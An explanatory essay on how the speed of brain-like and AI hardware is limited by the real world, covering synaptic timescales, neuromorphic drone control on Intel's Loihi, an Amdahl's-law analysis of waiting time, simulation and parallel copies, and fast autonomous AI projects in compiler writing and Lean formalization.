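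Indiveri and Liu (2015), in *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, describe more elaborate learning rules that depend on timing and also on average firing rates, the neuron's voltage and the current strength of the synapse. They put the window for a single change to a synapse at tens to hundreds of milliseconds and say the change can last from hours to weeks. The brain also learns by growing and removing connections, which is slower and takes minutes to days.

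None of this requires a machine to run at the brain's speed. The rule depends on Δt divided by τ, so if a machine makes both a thousand times shorter, each synapse changes by the same amount. The slower processes would have to speed up by the same factor, so a day's growth of new connections would take 86 seconds. The same rescaling applies to a network's voltages and delays. The learning synapses on BrainScaleS-1 already work on such a timescale, retaining traces of recent spikes for only a few hundred microseconds.

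The comparison of mammals can't show that absolute speed matters either, because all mammals have similar neurons and muscles, and no species has every process running ten times faster. The evidence shows that signals have to arrive at the right time relative to the brain's other processes. The simulation of the cortical microcircuit at 20 times the brain's speed fits this view, since Senk and colleagues apply the same accuracy check to fast and slow runs.

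### When the timing has to match the world

Steve Potter, a neuroengineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has connected living rat neurons to robots, thought that the brain's delays evolved to fit the timing of the real world and help the brain to learn. He also thought that AI researchers could learn from these delays, which computer designers usually try to remove. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015) summarises these views, which he shared with the researcher Katja Grace.

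A simple motion detector shows one way the delays could help. An object moving at one metre a second past two light sensors a centimetre apart reaches the second sensor 10 milliseconds after the first. If the circuit delays the first sensor's signal by 10 milliseconds, both signals reach the next neuron together and make it fire. If an engineer sped up the whole circuit a thousandfold, the delay would shrink to 10 microseconds, and the neuron would respond to objects moving at 1,000 metres a second instead of one.

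Buzsáki and colleagues similarly expect the brain's rhythms to suit the speed of muscles, because the proteins that make muscles contract work at much the same speed in all mammals. A brain that sent its muscles commands a thousand times faster would gain little, because the muscles couldn't follow them.

Potter's view is a good reason to give a machine delays of the right length where it senses and acts on the world, but a much weaker reason to slow down all of its thinking. A digital machine can record when each signal arrived, do something else for 10 milliseconds and then make the comparison. It could also run its vision and movement in real time and its planning much faster.

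Many analogue machines don't have that option. Indiveri and Liu explain that in Neurogrid, a Stanford machine with a million neurons, "time represents itself". The circuits respond to each signal as it arrives, without recording when it came or storing it for later, so their time constants have to match those of the signals. BrainScaleS-1 is too fast to interact with the ordinary world in this way.

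Engineers therefore have to slow down an analogue chip that will control a robot. *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (2019) puts the time constants that suit speech, gestures and robots' sensors at 5 to 500 milliseconds. Such long times are hard to achieve, because a circuit that charges in one millisecond would need a capacitor 500 times larger, or a current 500 times smaller, to take 500 milliseconds. Engineers make these chips slow on purpose, so their slowness is not evidence that brain-like circuits have to be slow.

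If robots and sensors are the most promising market for brain-like chips, as Katti and colleagues think, many of these chips may run in real time because their buyers need nothing faster.

### Two drones

Qiao, Mostafa and colleagues (2015) presented an early chip of this kind in *A reconfigurable on-line learning spiking neuromorphic processor comprising 256 neurons*. It could learn in real time but was tiny. Another team later used it to steer a robot towards a light. Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, flying a one-kilogram drone with a spiking network of 28,800 neurons on Intel's first Loihi chip. The drone carried a camera whose pixels register only changes in brightness. Four copies of the network each processed one corner of the image and estimated how the ground was moving. A final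 layer turned these estimates into commands for thrust and tilt.

The drone could hover, land and fly sideways, and the network updated its commands about 200 times a second. The Loihi chip drew 0.94 watts when idle and only 7 to 12 milliwatts more when it ran the network. In laboratory tests with the data already in memory, it made 274 to 1,637 updates a second, depending on how much was moving. A small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Nano, made about 25 with the same spiking network and about 80 with an ordinary network that was also more accurate than the spiking one. Loihi was slower in flight partly because the system had to prepare the camera's data and send it to the chip.

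In another experiment, a drone's motors limited how fast it could respond. *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021) describes a two-rotor drone on a bench that turned to follow a line on a rotating disk. The Loihi chip updated its estimate of the line's angle 20,000 times a second, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary processor. But the drone took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond, long enough for Loihi to make 2,000 to 3,000 updates.

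If each system needs one update before it can send a command, switching from the ordinary processor to Loihi would save 0.95 milliseconds out of more than 100, so the drone would react less than 1% sooner. The faster vision was still useful because it estimated the angle more accurately when the disk spun quickly. Extra speed can improve a machine's decisions even when it can't make the machine move much sooner.

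### How much faster thought helps in a slow world

The same reasoning applies to longer tasks. Suppose that a person spends a fraction w of a task waiting for the world and the rest of it thinking. A machine that thinks k times faster shortens only the thinking:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

This is Amdahl's law, with time spent waiting for the world in place of the serial part of a program. If a fifth of the task is waiting (w = 0.2), the speed-up can't exceed fivefold, however fast the machine computes.

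| Share of the task spent waiting | Thinks 10 times faster | Thinks 1,000 times faster | Thinks a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 909 | 9,900 |

For example, a scientist might spend 32 hours of a 40-hour project thinking and 8 hours waiting for experiments. A machine a thousand times faster would do the thinking in about two minutes but would still have to wait 8 hours for the experiments. Making it a million times faster instead would save only about two more minutes.

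The wait limits a machine much less if it has many projects. In those 8 hours, it could do the thinking for about 250 other projects of the same kind. With enough laboratories to run all the experiments at once, it would complete far more than five times as much work as the scientist. But working on other projects wouldn't finish the first one sooner if each of its experiments depended on the result of the last.

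A fast machine might also spend less time waiting, because it could take the equivalent of years to decide which experiments to run and so need fewer of them. If it needed only half as many, the limit in the example would rise from five to ten. Nobody knows how often extra thought can replace an experiment, though it surely varies a lot between fields.

Waiting for people could delay a fast machine more than waiting for motors. If someone takes 10 seconds to answer a question, the wait is equivalent to almost three hours for a machine running a thousand times faster than a person. The machine could work on something else while it waits, but a conversation with it would hardly go faster than one between two people.

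### Simulations, copies and work without waiting

A machine can avoid some waiting by practising in a simulated world. A simulator running at a thousand times real speed could provide a year of practice in under nine hours. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues trained their drone's controller in simulation by trying many controllers, making random changes to the best ones and repeating the process. The winning controller then flew the real drone without further training.

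It flew less well than in the simulation, however. It couldn't reach the fastest sideways speeds, partly because air resistance seemed higher than in the simulator. The simple controller also couldn't correct small, persistent errors, but a hand-tuned one could. Engineers know the physics of drones well enough to make a useful simulator. Simulating an untested drug's effects on a patient would be much harder, because those effects are what the experiment is meant to discover.

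The team trained the vision network on 25 minutes of recordings from the real drone, because simulating realistic camera images would have made training far too slow. A machine can replay recordings as fast as its hardware allows, so only the original recording has to happen in real time. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the drone had moved differently. This matters if Ahmad is right that the brain learns largely through its own movements.

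Many copies of a machine can also gather experience at the same time. A thousand robots that share what they learn would collect 2.7 years of experience in a day. Sharing should be easy for digital machines but harder for analogue ones, whose weights may be fitted to the faults of a particular chip. Copies can't shorten a process whose steps must happen in order. Finding out how a new material behaves after ten years outdoors takes ten years, no matter how many samples are tested, unless someone finds a way to age it faster.

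The work is easiest to divide when it takes place entirely inside computers. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The copies worked on the same code without a person actively guiding them. They produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The resulting compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. A programmer can test a compiler by running it, so the test takes only as long as the computer needs.

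Computer-checked mathematics involves even less contact with the outside world. An AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, completed such a proof in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about one every 32 seconds. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project on the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

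These projects show that AI can work very quickly when it doesn't have to wait for experiments or for people to check each step. The models ran on ordinary chips, so the projects are not evidence about brain-like hardware. They also don't show how fast a single mind could think. Axiom's average of about 21 lines a second was the combined output of many agents working at once, and in both projects human mathematicians had already found the main arguments.

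The speed also depended on letting a program do the checking. A person who read one line of Axiom's proof every second, for eight hours a day, would need about four years to finish it. If people had to read and approve the work themselves, reading would take most of the time, and a faster machine would make little difference.
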